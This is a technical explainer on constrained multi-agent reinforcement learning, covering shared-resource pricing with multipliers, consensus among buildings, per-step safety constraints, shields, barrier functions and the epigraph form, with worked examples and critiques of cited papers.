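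The agents also lose nothing by acting independently. Under any coordinated team policy, each agent's local occupancy measure satisfies that agent's own flow constraints, so the agent can reproduce it alone. The team needs little randomisation. With discounted totals, the program has a solution with no more non-zero entries than its 41 constraint rows. If the team visits all 40 local states, at most one agent has to randomise, and in only one of its states.

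### Why the right price is not enough

Suppose 20 households each decide every hour whether to run a heater. Running it for the hour gives a reward of 1 and uses 1 kWh, and total consumption may average at most 10 kWh per hour. The best total reward is therefore 10 per hour on average.

With a price μ per kWh, every household runs its heater if μ is below 1, and none does if μ is above 1. The dual problem gives an upper bound of 20 × max(0, 1 − μ) + 10μ, which is lowest at μ = 1, where it equals 10. So the duality gap is zero and the correct price is 1. But at that price, as with the two routes, every choice scores the same, including all the households always running their heaters, which uses 20 kWh, twice the limit.

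Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. Every optimal policy is among the best policies at the optimal multipliers, but those best policies may also include some that are unsafe or earn too little reward.

Their remedy, the policy with a moving multiplier as an input, is called state augmentation. For the heaters, the multiplier's update could be

μ ← max(0, μ + 0.1 × (total use − 10)/20).

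When the price μ is 0.98, all the households run their heaters and the price rises to 1.03. In the next hour none do, and the price falls back to 0.98. As in the two-route example, the price oscillates but average consumption is correct, at 10 kWh per hour. As long as the multiplier μ stays above zero, it accumulates past violations, so it also records how far the team has exceeded its limit.

An ordinary primal-dual method can produce the same average if it keeps learning during operation, but it has to relearn its policy whenever the multiplier changes. In the monitoring problem described earlier, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that one multiplier crossed its critical value at about run 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about run 390,000. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can switch immediately. In a second test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and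 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

However, limiting average consumption does not prevent peaks. The 20 households use 20 kWh in one hour and nothing in the next, because they all respond to the same price. Households that valued heating differently would switch at different prices, which would reduce the peaks somewhat. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also limit average consumption, although they describe the aim as avoiding critical peaks on the grid. Their formulation is better suited to a resource that can tolerate brief overloads, such as an energy budget, than to a cable that overheats.

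### Agreeing on a price without a centre

Training requires no communication. Each policy receives its building's local state and a price drawn at random between 0 and 15 for each training episode. Buildings of the same type can share a policy.

During operation, each building i keeps its own copy μ_i of the multiplier. Every hour it performs two updates:

μ_i ← max(0, μ_i + α(u_i − d/n))
μ_i ← μ_i + β(m_i − μ_i),

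where u_i is the building's consumption in that hour, m_i is the average of its neighbours' multipliers, and α and β are step sizes. The first update raises the price if the building uses more than an equal share of the limit. The second moves its price towards those of its neighbours, and the buildings can repeat it several times per hour. Kahe and Kebriaei also average copies of a multiplier, but their agents observe the joint state and action. Here, a building receives only one number from each neighbour.

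Related work uses the same mechanism to divide tasks among agents. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2024) let agents pass multipliers over a network. The multipliers oscillate, which makes the agents alternate between tasks. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this to networks whose links appear and disappear at random, including networks that are sometimes disconnected.

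### The bound on violations

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that, in the long run, total average consumption is at most

d + L√n · ασ · ρ^k/(1 − ρ^k) + nδ.

L is the most that one building's consumption can change per unit of price, and σ measures how much consumption differs between buildings. The number of averaging rounds per hour is k. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much disagreement remains after one round and is smaller in a well-connected network. The last term allows for an error of up to δ in each building's learned policy.

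The paper's main test has seven buildings, two of them with double demand, and uses α = β = 0.01. The largest measured value of L is 8.44 kWh. If consumption is proportional to demand, σ is about 6 kWh. The next table compares the resulting middle term of the bound with a limit of 47 kWh for two possible networks.

| Network of seven buildings | One round per hour | 100 rounds per hour |
|---|---|---|
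| Every building linked to every other | 113 kWh | 0.6 kWh |
| Buildings linked in a line | about 1,000 kWh | about 9 kWh |

Connectivity therefore matters a great deal, but with one round per hour, as in the experiments, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful. With β = 0.01, no network of seven buildings can have a spectral gap, 1 − ρ, above 0.012, yet Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that one round is enough because their networks have a large gap.

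The bound also relies on two conflicting assumptions. The first is that consumption under the optimal policies changes smoothly with the price. In the heater example, a household's consumption jumps from 1 kWh to 0 when the price passes 1. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that exact policies in small problems jump like this, but point out that a neural network's output changes smoothly with its inputs. The second assumption is that the learned policy stays close to the optimal one at every price. A smooth policy cannot reproduce the heater's jump, so its error must reach at least half a kWh near μ = 1. For 20 households, the last term of the bound is then at least 10 kWh, as large as the limit itself.

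A further assumption, that the common price converges to the correct one, can fail if some buildings have more neighbours than others. The averaging rule gives each building a weight proportional to its number of neighbours. Suppose three buildings in a line share a limit of 3 kWh, and at the current price the two at the ends use 1.1 kWh each and the middle one uses 0.9. The middle building has two neighbours and each end has one, so the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The weighted excess is

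¼ × 0.1 − ½ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0,

so the price has no tendency to change, although the total is 3.1 kWh. More averaging rounds would not help. The buildings could avoid this problem if both ends of every link gave each other's multiplier the same weight, because every building would then count equally.

### Seven buildings

The buildings have solar panels and batteries, and the data on demand, prices and sunshine come from CityLearn, a benchmark for urban energy management. To minimise the electricity bill, each agent decides how much energy to take from the grid and the battery, and it may postpone demand. A second, local multiplier enforces the constraint that each building must meet all its demand on average. Without this constraint, a building could save money by never supplying the energy.

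Average grid consumption had to stay below 27% of peak demand, or 47.14 kWh per hour for the seven buildings. With consensus, the buildings met both requirements over 3,000 hours. Without consensus, total consumption also stayed below the limit, but only because postponed demand kept growing. The multipliers of the two high-demand buildings rose to their cap of 15.

The update rule explains this failure. If the buildings do not average their multipliers, each must keep its own consumption below d/n, an equal share of the limit. With the limit at 27% of peak demand, this share is 6.7 kWh. If consumption is proportional to demand, a high-demand building needs about 10 kWh and an ordinary one about 5 kWh, so the high-demand buildings cannot meet their demand within their shares, while the others have capacity to spare. This estimate also fits the failures without consensus at limits of 30% and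 40%, since an equal share is only about 10 kWh even at 40%. The experiment shows that a common price works better than equal quotas, but quotas in proportion to demand might also have worked.

With a limit of 20%, the buildings failed even with consensus. This is not surprising, since they used about 26% of peak demand when they met their needs.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also compared their distributed method with a central oracle that sees total consumption and sets one price for everyone. Over ten paired runs, both methods always met the limit, and the distributed method cost 0.086% more on average. Both used the same trained policies, so the result measures only the added cost of setting the price locally, not how close either method was to the best possible policy.

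The comparison is also a fairly weak test. The average price was 1.49 with consensus and 2.11 with the oracle, yet consumption differed by only about 0.001 kWh. In this range, the price seems to have little effect on total consumption, probably because the buildings have to meet their demand eventually and the batteries charge from solar power. Both versions left about 5% of the permitted capacity unused, and in an exact solution the price is zero when the limit has spare capacity.

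A separate test supports the use of an adaptive grid multiplier. The researchers trained agents at 414 fixed pairs of grid and demand multipliers, and only seven pairs met the grid limit without letting postponed demand grow. The grid multiplier in these seven pairs was between 6 and 15, well above its averages in the adaptive runs. Fixing the multiplier at its average from an adaptive run is therefore not a safe choice.

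They then used one of the seven pairs to train four standard multi-agent methods with fixed penalties. Two, including MAPPO, stayed near the limit, and the other two exceeded it. None of the four adjusted its multipliers, so this comparison doesn't show how well MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian would do.

### From seven buildings to a thousand

Training the two policies, one for each type of building, took 27 minutes. The same policies can run in any number of buildings, so Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also tested teams of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. Running time grew linearly with the number of buildings, and the multipliers converged to a common value in every case. The researchers compared costs with the oracle only for seven buildings, and for the larger teams they measured only running time and whether the multipliers agreed.

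They compare their largest team with those in earlier work on constrained teams. The smallest of these teams is from Safe Dec-PG, a decentralised policy-gradient method that Songtao Lu and colleagues published in 2021.

| Method | Dynamics | Growth in computation, as listed | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Dec-PG | Coupled | Exponential in n | 5 |
| Gu and colleagues | Coupled | Exponential in n | 8 |
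| Ying and colleagues | Coupled | Exponential in κ | 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coupled | Exponential in κ | 12 |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Separate | Linear in n | 1,000 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ. Coordinating a thousand buildings that share a budget is in many ways easier than coordinating eight agents that control parts of the same robot. Gu and colleagues and Ying and colleagues also limit expected costs or visits over a whole run, although the original comparison labels the limits in its first four rows as per-step safety constraints. Elsewhere in that paper, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe the constraints in this literature as "per-step or cumulative".

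### Quotas instead of a price

A team can also share a resource by giving each agent a quota. For a fixed total, the best quotas make the agents' multipliers equal, as long as no agent has reached the most or least it can use. In the earlier example with two drivers, an extra unit of permitted risk was worth 30 to A and 15 to B, so moving 0.01 of the allowance from B to A raises the total reward by 0.15. With one multiplier on the shared limit, the agents can find such a division without anyone setting quotas.

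*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) uses quotas for devices that can send computing tasks to a shared server. The server gets slower as more devices use it. Each device has a limit on how often it may use the server and solves its own CMDP under that limit. The method updates the limits much more slowly than the policies, moving them in the direction that improves the team's objective. Each device needs only three evaluations of its own policy to estimate this direction, however many devices there are.

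To keep the problems separate, every device assumes that the number of others on the server equals the sum of their quotas. This works if delays grow linearly with the number of users and the devices use their full quotas. Otherwise it can underestimate congestion. Suppose the delay is the square of the number of other users, and two other devices each use the server half the time, independently. The estimated delay is 1² = 1, but the true average is ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 1.5. Fox and colleagues report better results than with centralised and independent learners, but only in toy environments.

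### When costs do not add up

Separate dynamics make the problem easy only if rewards and costs are also sums over agents and the resource is divisible. In an example from the 2011 paper on weakly coupled agents, two delivery agents share two trucks, one forklift and one mechanic. A forklift cannot be divided, so the average of two workable allocations may not be workable. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that exact methods for teams with a joint budget can handle only a few dozen agents.

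Collisions cause a different problem because they depend on pairs of agents. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) keeps the agents' transitions separate but allows rewards and costs for each pair. It states that strong duality holds if some policy meets the limits with slack. The doorway with entry limits is a counterexample. Its transitions are separate because both robots move to a final state whatever they do, and the policy where both wait meets the limits with slack. But the reward depends on whether exactly one robot enters, and the duality gap is ½.

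The method learns two Q-functions for pairs of agents, one for the objective and one for the constraint. All pairs share these two functions, so ten agents with 45 pairs need no more networks than three agents with three pairs. Before acting, the agents exchange messages about how well each of their possible actions would fit with the others' actions, and then choose a joint action. The multiplier μ combines the two Q-functions only when the agents make this choice, so an operator can change the balance between reward and safety without retraining. Suppose action A has an objective value of 10 and a constraint value of −5, while action B has 9 and −1. At μ = 0 the agent chooses A, but at μ = 0.5 it chooses B, because B's combined value is 8.5 and A's is 7.5.

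In navigation tasks with 3 to 10 agents, this gave better combinations of reward and safety than several standard methods, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, which the researchers trained separately for each fixed penalty. The largest group in the electricity study had 100 times as many agents as the largest navigation team. The navigation agents also have to coordinate their actions at every step, whereas the buildings exchange only prices.

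### Dividing the penalty for a joint violation

When the agents' dynamics are also coupled, a team can still divide the penalty for a joint violation among its members, though the budget and the multiplier are not divided. SafeDiSTL, a method by Zheng and colleagues, divides the penalty this way for robots that share a payload.

The cost of a run is its largest violation. If a payload overlaps an obstacle by 2 cm, then 5 cm, then 3 cm, the method records increases of 2, 3 and 0 cm, for a total of 5 cm. It divides each increase among the agents in proportion to how sensitive the whole run's violation is to each agent's action at that step. If these sensitivities are in the ratio 4:1:1 when the overlap grows by 3 cm, the first agent receives a penalty of 6 cm and the other two receive 1.5 cm each, so the average is still 3 cm. The penalties affect only the policy updates. The multiplier depends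 on the undivided cost, so an agent cannot make the team appear safer by shifting its penalty to others.

The sensitivity measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so an agent steering the payload away from the obstacle may receive the largest penalty. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the divided penalties do not give an unbiased estimate of the true gradient.

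The experiments cover three tasks. In the first, three robots push a payload past obstacles. In the second, four agents pass through two barriers while staying close enough to communicate. The table shows how often the team reached its goal without any violation. The last column gives the best result among versions that divided the penalty equally.

| Task | MAPPO (no limit) | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL | Equal penalties |
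|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload, 1 obstacle | 8.8% | 7.0% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| Payload, 2 obstacles | 2.5% | 4.5% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Payload, 3 obstacles | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| Navigation | 0.8% | 32.8% | 43.9% | 12.0% |

The comparison with equal penalties is the best evidence that the division helps, because the rest of the method stays nearly the same. The advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian may have other causes too, since that method used a different cost and a separate network for each agent. SafeDiSTL is also far from safe. With three obstacles, it avoided contact in only 17% of runs, compared with 21% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

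In the third task, six traffic regions control how many vehicles enter a shared centre, which becomes congested if too many arrive. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, which ignores the limit, and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 43%. Both kept the time above the limit below 1% of MAPPO's. But a version that penalised all agents equally completed 79% and avoided congestion almost as well. This may be because the regions' contributions add up at the centre, as the buildings' consumption does on the grid, so there is less to gain from singling out one agent.

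## Safety at every step instead of on average

Almost every limit so far has applied to an expected total or a long-run average, and a policy can meet such a limit while being very unsafe in some episodes. The Safety-Gymnasium tests allowed an average cost of 25 per episode. A policy with no cost in 95% of episodes and 500 unsafe steps in the other 5% averages exactly 25, so it meets the limit. The doorway robots, with a collision limit of 0.05, may collide on one attempt in 20. At that rate, the probability of at least one collision in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

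Discounting weakens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, a collision with a cost of 1 at step 300 adds only 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049 to the discounted total, so two vehicles that are certain to collide at step 300 still meet a limit of 0.05.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, replace the limit on the total with a state-wise constraint,

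h(s_t) ≥ 0 at every step t,

where h is a function of the joint state, such as the gap between two vehicles. If there are several safety requirements, h is the smallest of their margins. The team maximises its discounted reward subject to this constraint.

A CMDP with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and a limit of zero expresses the same requirement. But no policy can then have a cost below the limit, so the optimal Lagrange multipliers have no upper bound, as in the two-route example with a limit of zero.

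With a state-wise constraint, on the other hand, the agents don't need a shared coin to randomize their actions together. The constraint rules out certain joint actions in each state, and choosing among the remaining ones is an ordinary unconstrained problem. If every agent sees the joint state, some deterministic policy is then optimal.

### When it is already too late to brake

Two vehicles approach each other on a single-track road, each at 20 m/s, with a gap of h metres between them. Both can brake at 5 m/s², so each needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. At h = 60 the constraint holds comfortably, but a collision is already certain because the vehicles need 80 m between them even if both brake at once.

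Li and Azizan call this the feasibility problem: from some states that meet the constraint, every policy leads to a violation later. Maximising reward from such a state makes no sense, because no feasible policy exists there. The team has to stay inside a smaller set of states, from which it can remain safe forever. Control theorists call this a controlled invariant set. If both vehicles brake as hard as they can, it contains the states with

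gap ≥ (v_1² + v_2²)/(2 × 5),

which is 80 m when both drive at 20 m/s.

For more complicated systems, the agents can find the set from the safety value function of a joint policy,

V_h(s) = the lowest value of γ_h^(t+1) h(s_t) over all steps t, starting from s_0 = s,

where γ_h is a separate discount factor between 0 and 1. The value is negative exactly when the policy violates the constraint at some step. From a gap of 60 m, the braking vehicles would end up 20 m past each other, so V_h is negative. From 100 m, they stop with 20 m to spare. It follows from the definition that

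V_h(s) = γ_h min{ h(s), V_h(s′) },

where s′ is the next state. Applying this equation repeatedly to any starting guess gives the right answer, because each pass shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ_h.

In this version of the function, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, because the discount factor pushes the later terms towards zero and so their lowest value cannot be positive. V_h separates safe states from unsafe ones but doesn't measure how safe a state is. Li and Azizan note that other versions include an extra term, which they leave out for simplicity. With that term, safe states can have positive values.

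The safe set has to be defined for the team, because each vehicle's safety depends on what the other does. At a gap of 100 m, vehicle 1 is safe if both vehicles brake. If vehicle 2 keeps driving, it will hit vehicle 1 even if vehicle 1 stops after 40 m. Unless vehicle 1 can reverse, no distance is safe from a vehicle that never brakes.

### A safety policy and a task policy for each agent

The algorithm by Li and Azizan, multi-agent dual policy iteration, gives each agent two policies. The safety policies ignore reward and try to keep the team as safe as possible, while the task policies pursue reward wherever the safety policies could still rescue the team. Each iteration has four steps:

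1. The agents compute V_h for their current safety policies. They then improve these policies one agent at a time, each taking account of the changes that earlier agents have just made. They may repeat this step several times.
2. They recalculate the known safe set, which contains every state where V_h is at least zero.
3. Outside the known safe set, each task policy copies the safety policy.
4. Inside it, the agents improve their task policies one at a time. Each may choose only actions that, together with the others' current choices, lead to another state in the set.

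The fourth step prevents two agents from using the same slack. Suppose the vehicles are 83 m apart and choose their actions every 0.1 seconds. A vehicle that coasts for one step covers 2 m and then needs another 40 m to stop. The two vehicles need 82 m in total if one coasts while the other brakes, but 84 m if both coast, so only one can safely coast. When vehicle 1 updates first and decides to coast, vehicle 2 sees this decision and has to brake. Under the practical version of MACPO, each vehicle would check its new policy against the other's old one, and both could decide to coast.

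An agent always has at least one permitted action. The safety values never fall from one iteration to the next, so whatever the agent was doing in a known safe state remains permitted. In a newly added state, the task policies begin as copies of the safety policies, whose actions keep the team in the safe set by definition.

Updating one agent at a time also saves computation. With 20 agents and three actions each, an update compares 60 actions in each state instead of 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) joint actions. But the algorithm still goes through every joint state. Li and Azizan write that evaluating a policy typically takes time proportional to the number of agents, but this can't be true if each agent adds its own local state to the joint state, because the number of joint states then grows exponentially with the number of agents.

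### Short of the team optimum

Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium on the safe set that the safety policies have found. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and exact calculations. They call the result "person-by-person optimal" rather than team-optimal.

As with the algorithm of Alatur and colleagues, the equilibrium can be poor. Suppose robot 1's passage through the doorway is worth 1 to the team and robot 2's is worth 10, and both start by waiting. If robot 1 updates first, it enters, and robot 2 then has to wait. Neither can improve the outcome alone, because robot 1 would lose the reward of 1 by waiting and robot 2 would cause a collision by entering. The team earns 1 forever, but it would have earned 10 if robot 2 had updated first. The algorithm shuffles the update order at random, so which outcome the team gets is also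 random.

The safety policies can get stuck as well, which makes the known safe set too small. Suppose the two vehicles are 60 m apart, too close to stop in time. Each is 2 m wide, and swerving moves a vehicle 1.1 m sideways. If neither swerves, they overlap by 2 m when they meet. If only one does, they overlap by 0.9 m. If each swerves to its own right, they pass with 0.2 m to spare.

Suppose h is −1 for contact and 1 otherwise, and both vehicles start by driving straight. If only one vehicle swerves, they still make contact and h stays at −1, so neither vehicle has a reason to change, and the algorithm treats the state as if contact were unavoidable. Suppose instead that h is the sideways clearance in metres. Vehicle 1 swerves because this raises h from −2 to −0.9, and vehicle 2 then swerves to the matching side because this raises h to 0.2. Both versions of h describe the same safety requirement,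 but only the second leads the vehicles to the safe manoeuvre.

No single agent can enlarge the final safe set by changing its own safety policy, but the set depends on the starting policies and the order of the updates. The algorithm cannot distinguish states where a violation is unavoidable from states where agents could avoid it only by changing their policies together. In both cases, it ignores reward and tries to make the violation as mild or as late as possible.

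### MADAC

For continuous states and actions, Li and Azizan replace the tables with neural networks. In their algorithm, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), each agent has one network for its task policy and one for its safety policy. Two central networks estimate reward and two estimate safety values. The agents can no longer list their permitted actions, so each has a Lagrange multiplier that penalises actions with a negative safety value.

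Li and Azizan acknowledge that MADAC does not in general inherit the strict guarantees. Even small errors in approximating the safety value function matter, because a state counts as safe only if its estimated value is at least zero, and the true value of every safe state is exactly zero. Any underestimate therefore makes a safe state count as unsafe. MADAC uses the lower of two estimates, so if their errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, three quarters of safe states would count as unsafe. Distant dangers are also hard to detect, because their values are close to zero. With γ_h = 0.9, a 1 m overlap 50 steps ahead has a value of only about −0.005.

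A related problem is that the multiplier can fall only because the networks make errors. It rises when the average estimated safety value in a batch is negative and falls when the average is positive, but exact values are never positive.

The tests used three simulated robots whose joints Li and Azizan divided among two to four agents.

| Robot | Agents | Limits at every step |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 | Torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
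| Walker2D | 2 or 3 | Torso height from 1.0 to 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Torso height from 0.2 to 1.0, cosine of the tilt at least −0.7, no contact with walls |

The tilt limit for the Ant is loose, since it allows the body to lean by up to 134 degrees.

Li and Azizan report the results as training curves averaged over five random seeds. In all six set-ups, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and violated the limits no more often than either. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but violated the limits more often on the other two robots. MACPO did not reach zero violations even on HalfCheetah, the simplest robot. HAPPO and its off-policy counterpart HASAC, which both ignore the limits, violated them heavily throughout.

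Part of MADAC's advantage in reward may come from building on HASAC, which reuses old data, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do not. On the Ant, MADAC got a substantially higher reward than HAPPO, even though HAPPO has no safety limits. A fairer comparison would have included a safe method built on HASAC with an ordinary cumulative limit.

MADAC was also unsafe during training. On HalfCheetah, it quickly learned to run fast and broke the speed limit more often than MACPO did at that stage. It slowed down only later.

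### Shields and local promises

A shield prevents safety violations by removing dangerous actions before an agent can choose them. With a central controller, the shield can permit every safe joint action. If the agents choose separately, each needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of one action from each list must be safe.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows what this excludes with an example equivalent to the doorway. Three joint actions are safe: both robots wait, only robot 1 enters, or only robot 2 enters. If both robots' lists include "enter", both can enter and collide, so separate lists can keep at most two of the three safe joint actions. If each list has to be safe whatever the other robot does, both lists contain only "wait", and neither robot ever gets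 through.

Adalat and colleagues let the agents rely on each other's promises. If robot 2 promises always to wait, robot 1's list can include "enter". A contract contains one promise for each agent, written in a temporal logic that can express rules with words such as "always" and "until". Together, the promises must imply the team's safety requirement.

The agents' promises may depend on one another, so a computer checks the whole contract at once. It starts with every possible situation, including the status of each promise. It removes a situation if a promise is broken there, or if no set of lists of permitted actions keeps every possible outcome among the remaining situations. It repeats this until there are no more situations to remove. The contract is valid if the starting situation remains. This resembles the search for a controlled invariant set, but here every combination of permitted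 actions has to be safe, so the agents can explore freely within their lists.

Earlier work by Brorholt and colleagues required ordering the agents so that each one relies only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. The simultaneous check doesn't need such an order.

Adalat and colleagues prove that a valid contract keeps the team safe from the first step of training. The proof assumes that a finite model exactly captures everything relevant to safety and that each agent can work out its own list from what it observes. If at least one of the available contracts permits the best safe policy, the team loses no reward by using shields.

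During training, the agents follow one valid contract for a block of five or ten episodes, record the team's reward, and gradually favour contracts that yield more. They have to agree on each switch, but they switch only between episodes and don't need to communicate during an episode.

| Task | Safety requirement | Contracts checked | Valid contracts | Shield without promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
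| Car Platoon | Following distances stay within bounds | 12,001 | 22 | Possible |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | Impossible |
| Flatland | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Possible |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Possible |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always return until the goal is reached | 2 | 1 | Impossible |
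| RWARE | Empty robots don't block requested deliveries | 1,369 | 16 | Impossible |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. Without promises, the runner has to assume a door might close behind it, so it can never go through. In the valid contract, both door-holders promise to stay on their plates until the team reaches the goal, so the runner may cross.

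Where shields were possible without promises, adding contracts raised the reward to close to that of a centrally controlled team with a shield. But the tasks are small, with two or three controlled agents in the default versions and several grids no larger than 7 by 4. Checking contracts requires combining the environment's states with the status of every promise, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the team. Some of the requirements, such as avoiding failed attempts to load food, also concern teamwork more than physical harm.

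### Barrier functions and constraint manifolds

Control engineers often enforce safety with a control barrier function, h, which is positive in the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some α > 0. A system can thus approach the boundary, but only ever more slowly. For the vehicles on the single-track road, let h be the gap minus the braking distance. At a gap of 100 m, h is 20 m. With α = 0.5 per second, h may shrink by at most 10 m per second, and the vehicles have to brake at 3.75 m/s² straight away, although they could safely coast a little longer. A larger α would let them brake later.

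At every time step, the controller usually solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the permitted action closest to the one the learned policy prefers. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces these programs with a direct formula. For a limit of the form h ≤ 0, the method adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 and requires h + μ = 0. The states that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the formula removes any part of an action that would move the system off this surface. In the paper's comparison, training took 8 to 10 hours with this method and more than five days with quadratic programs.

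In the method by Guo and colleagues, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby subgoal, and a fixed controller steers the agent towards it while avoiding collisions. The safety distance includes a term v²/(2a), where v is the speed at which two agents approach each other. For two agents, a is twice the braking capacity of one. The vehicles on the single-track road approach each other at 40 m/s, so the term is again 40²/(2 × 10) = 80 m, which is enough only if both vehicles brake.

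Guo and colleagues prove that agents that start safe stay safe. The theorem applies in continuous time to agents that don't directly affect one another's motion and that know their neighbours' positions and velocities. It also requires that the number of limits an agent has just reached not exceed the number of directions in which it can steer, so it doesn't cover a robot on a flat floor with three neighbours at the minimum distance. The proof builds on a single-agent result that assumes a feasible action exists, but the controlled invariant set is meant to establish whether one does.

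The proof has another gap. The safety distance depends on the closing speed, so how fast the margin changes depends on the other agent's acceleration. Each agent needs this acceleration to compute its correction, but the other agent is choosing it at the same moment, and the agent can't infer it from positions and velocities.

The next table gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe throughout a run, followed by the percentage that stayed safe and also reached their goals.

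| Task | Steering straight for the goal | With the manifold controller | With learned subgoals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| LidarTarget | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| LidarLine | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| LidarBicycle | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| LinearDrone | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
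| CrazyFlie | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

The fixed controller provides most of the safety, while learning mainly helps the agents reach their goals. On LidarBicycle, the controller alone reduced the success rate, because safe agents can block one another. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to time steps of finite length, neighbours that the controller leaves out, and limited sensing. Their theorem covers none of these. They trained the policies with three agents, and safety remained almost perfect in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles. They note that the method is less suitable for tasks in which robots have to touch or carry things.

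The guarantee becomes much weaker if a network learns the correction. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to imitate the solutions of the quadratic programs. Training penalizes violations of the barrier condition, but nothing enforces the condition when the agents act.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks reached |
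|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Neural barrier function | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Deng and colleagues claim "zero-violation" safety but report a 3.3% violation rate for the neural barrier function. MACPO, a method with cumulative limits, had fewer violations, although its agents reached fewer landmarks. It is also unclear what the violation rate measures, because they define it as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would make the neural barrier function's rate 17.1%.

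### A target for the reward

The epigraph form avoids both multipliers and corrections to individual actions. It turns the reward into a requirement. For a target z, the team looks for the policy with the highest value of

min{ total reward − z, lowest safety margin during the run }.

If the best value is at least zero, some policy is safe and earns at least the target z. The team then searches for the largest z it can reach.

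Suppose the fast route earns 10 but has a safety margin of −1, while the slow route earns 4 with a margin of 1. At z = 4, the slow route scores min{0, 1} = 0, so the target can be met safely. At z = 5, both routes score −1, so it can't, and the best safe reward is 4. No multiplier has to grow without bound, but the learner has to solve the problem for a range of targets, and a team has to agree on one of them. *Solving stabilize-avoid optimal control via epigraph form and deep reinforcement learning* (So and Fan, 2023) combines this form with deep reinforcement learning for a single agent.

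### What stricter safety costs

Safety at every step depends on knowing how the system behaves. Suppose the road is wet and the vehicles can brake at only 4 m/s². Each needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a gap of 90 m, which was safe in the earlier calculation, ends in a collision. The vehicles could always plan for a wet road, but they would have to brake 20 m earlier on a dry one. A learned safety value function needs no formula for the braking distance, but it can be wrong about the states near the boundary that the agents rarely visit.

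Requiring safety at every step is even more restrictive when transitions are random. Li and Azizan extend their theory to this case by requiring safety in every outcome with a positive probability, however small. Suppose each vehicle's brakes fail with a probability of one in a million at each step, independently of earlier steps. The brakes could then fail at every step until the vehicles meet, so the safe set contains no state in which the vehicles are driving towards each other. Braking early and not braking at all both violate the requirement, although braking early is far safer. A limit on the probability of a collision can allow braking early and still rule out not braking.
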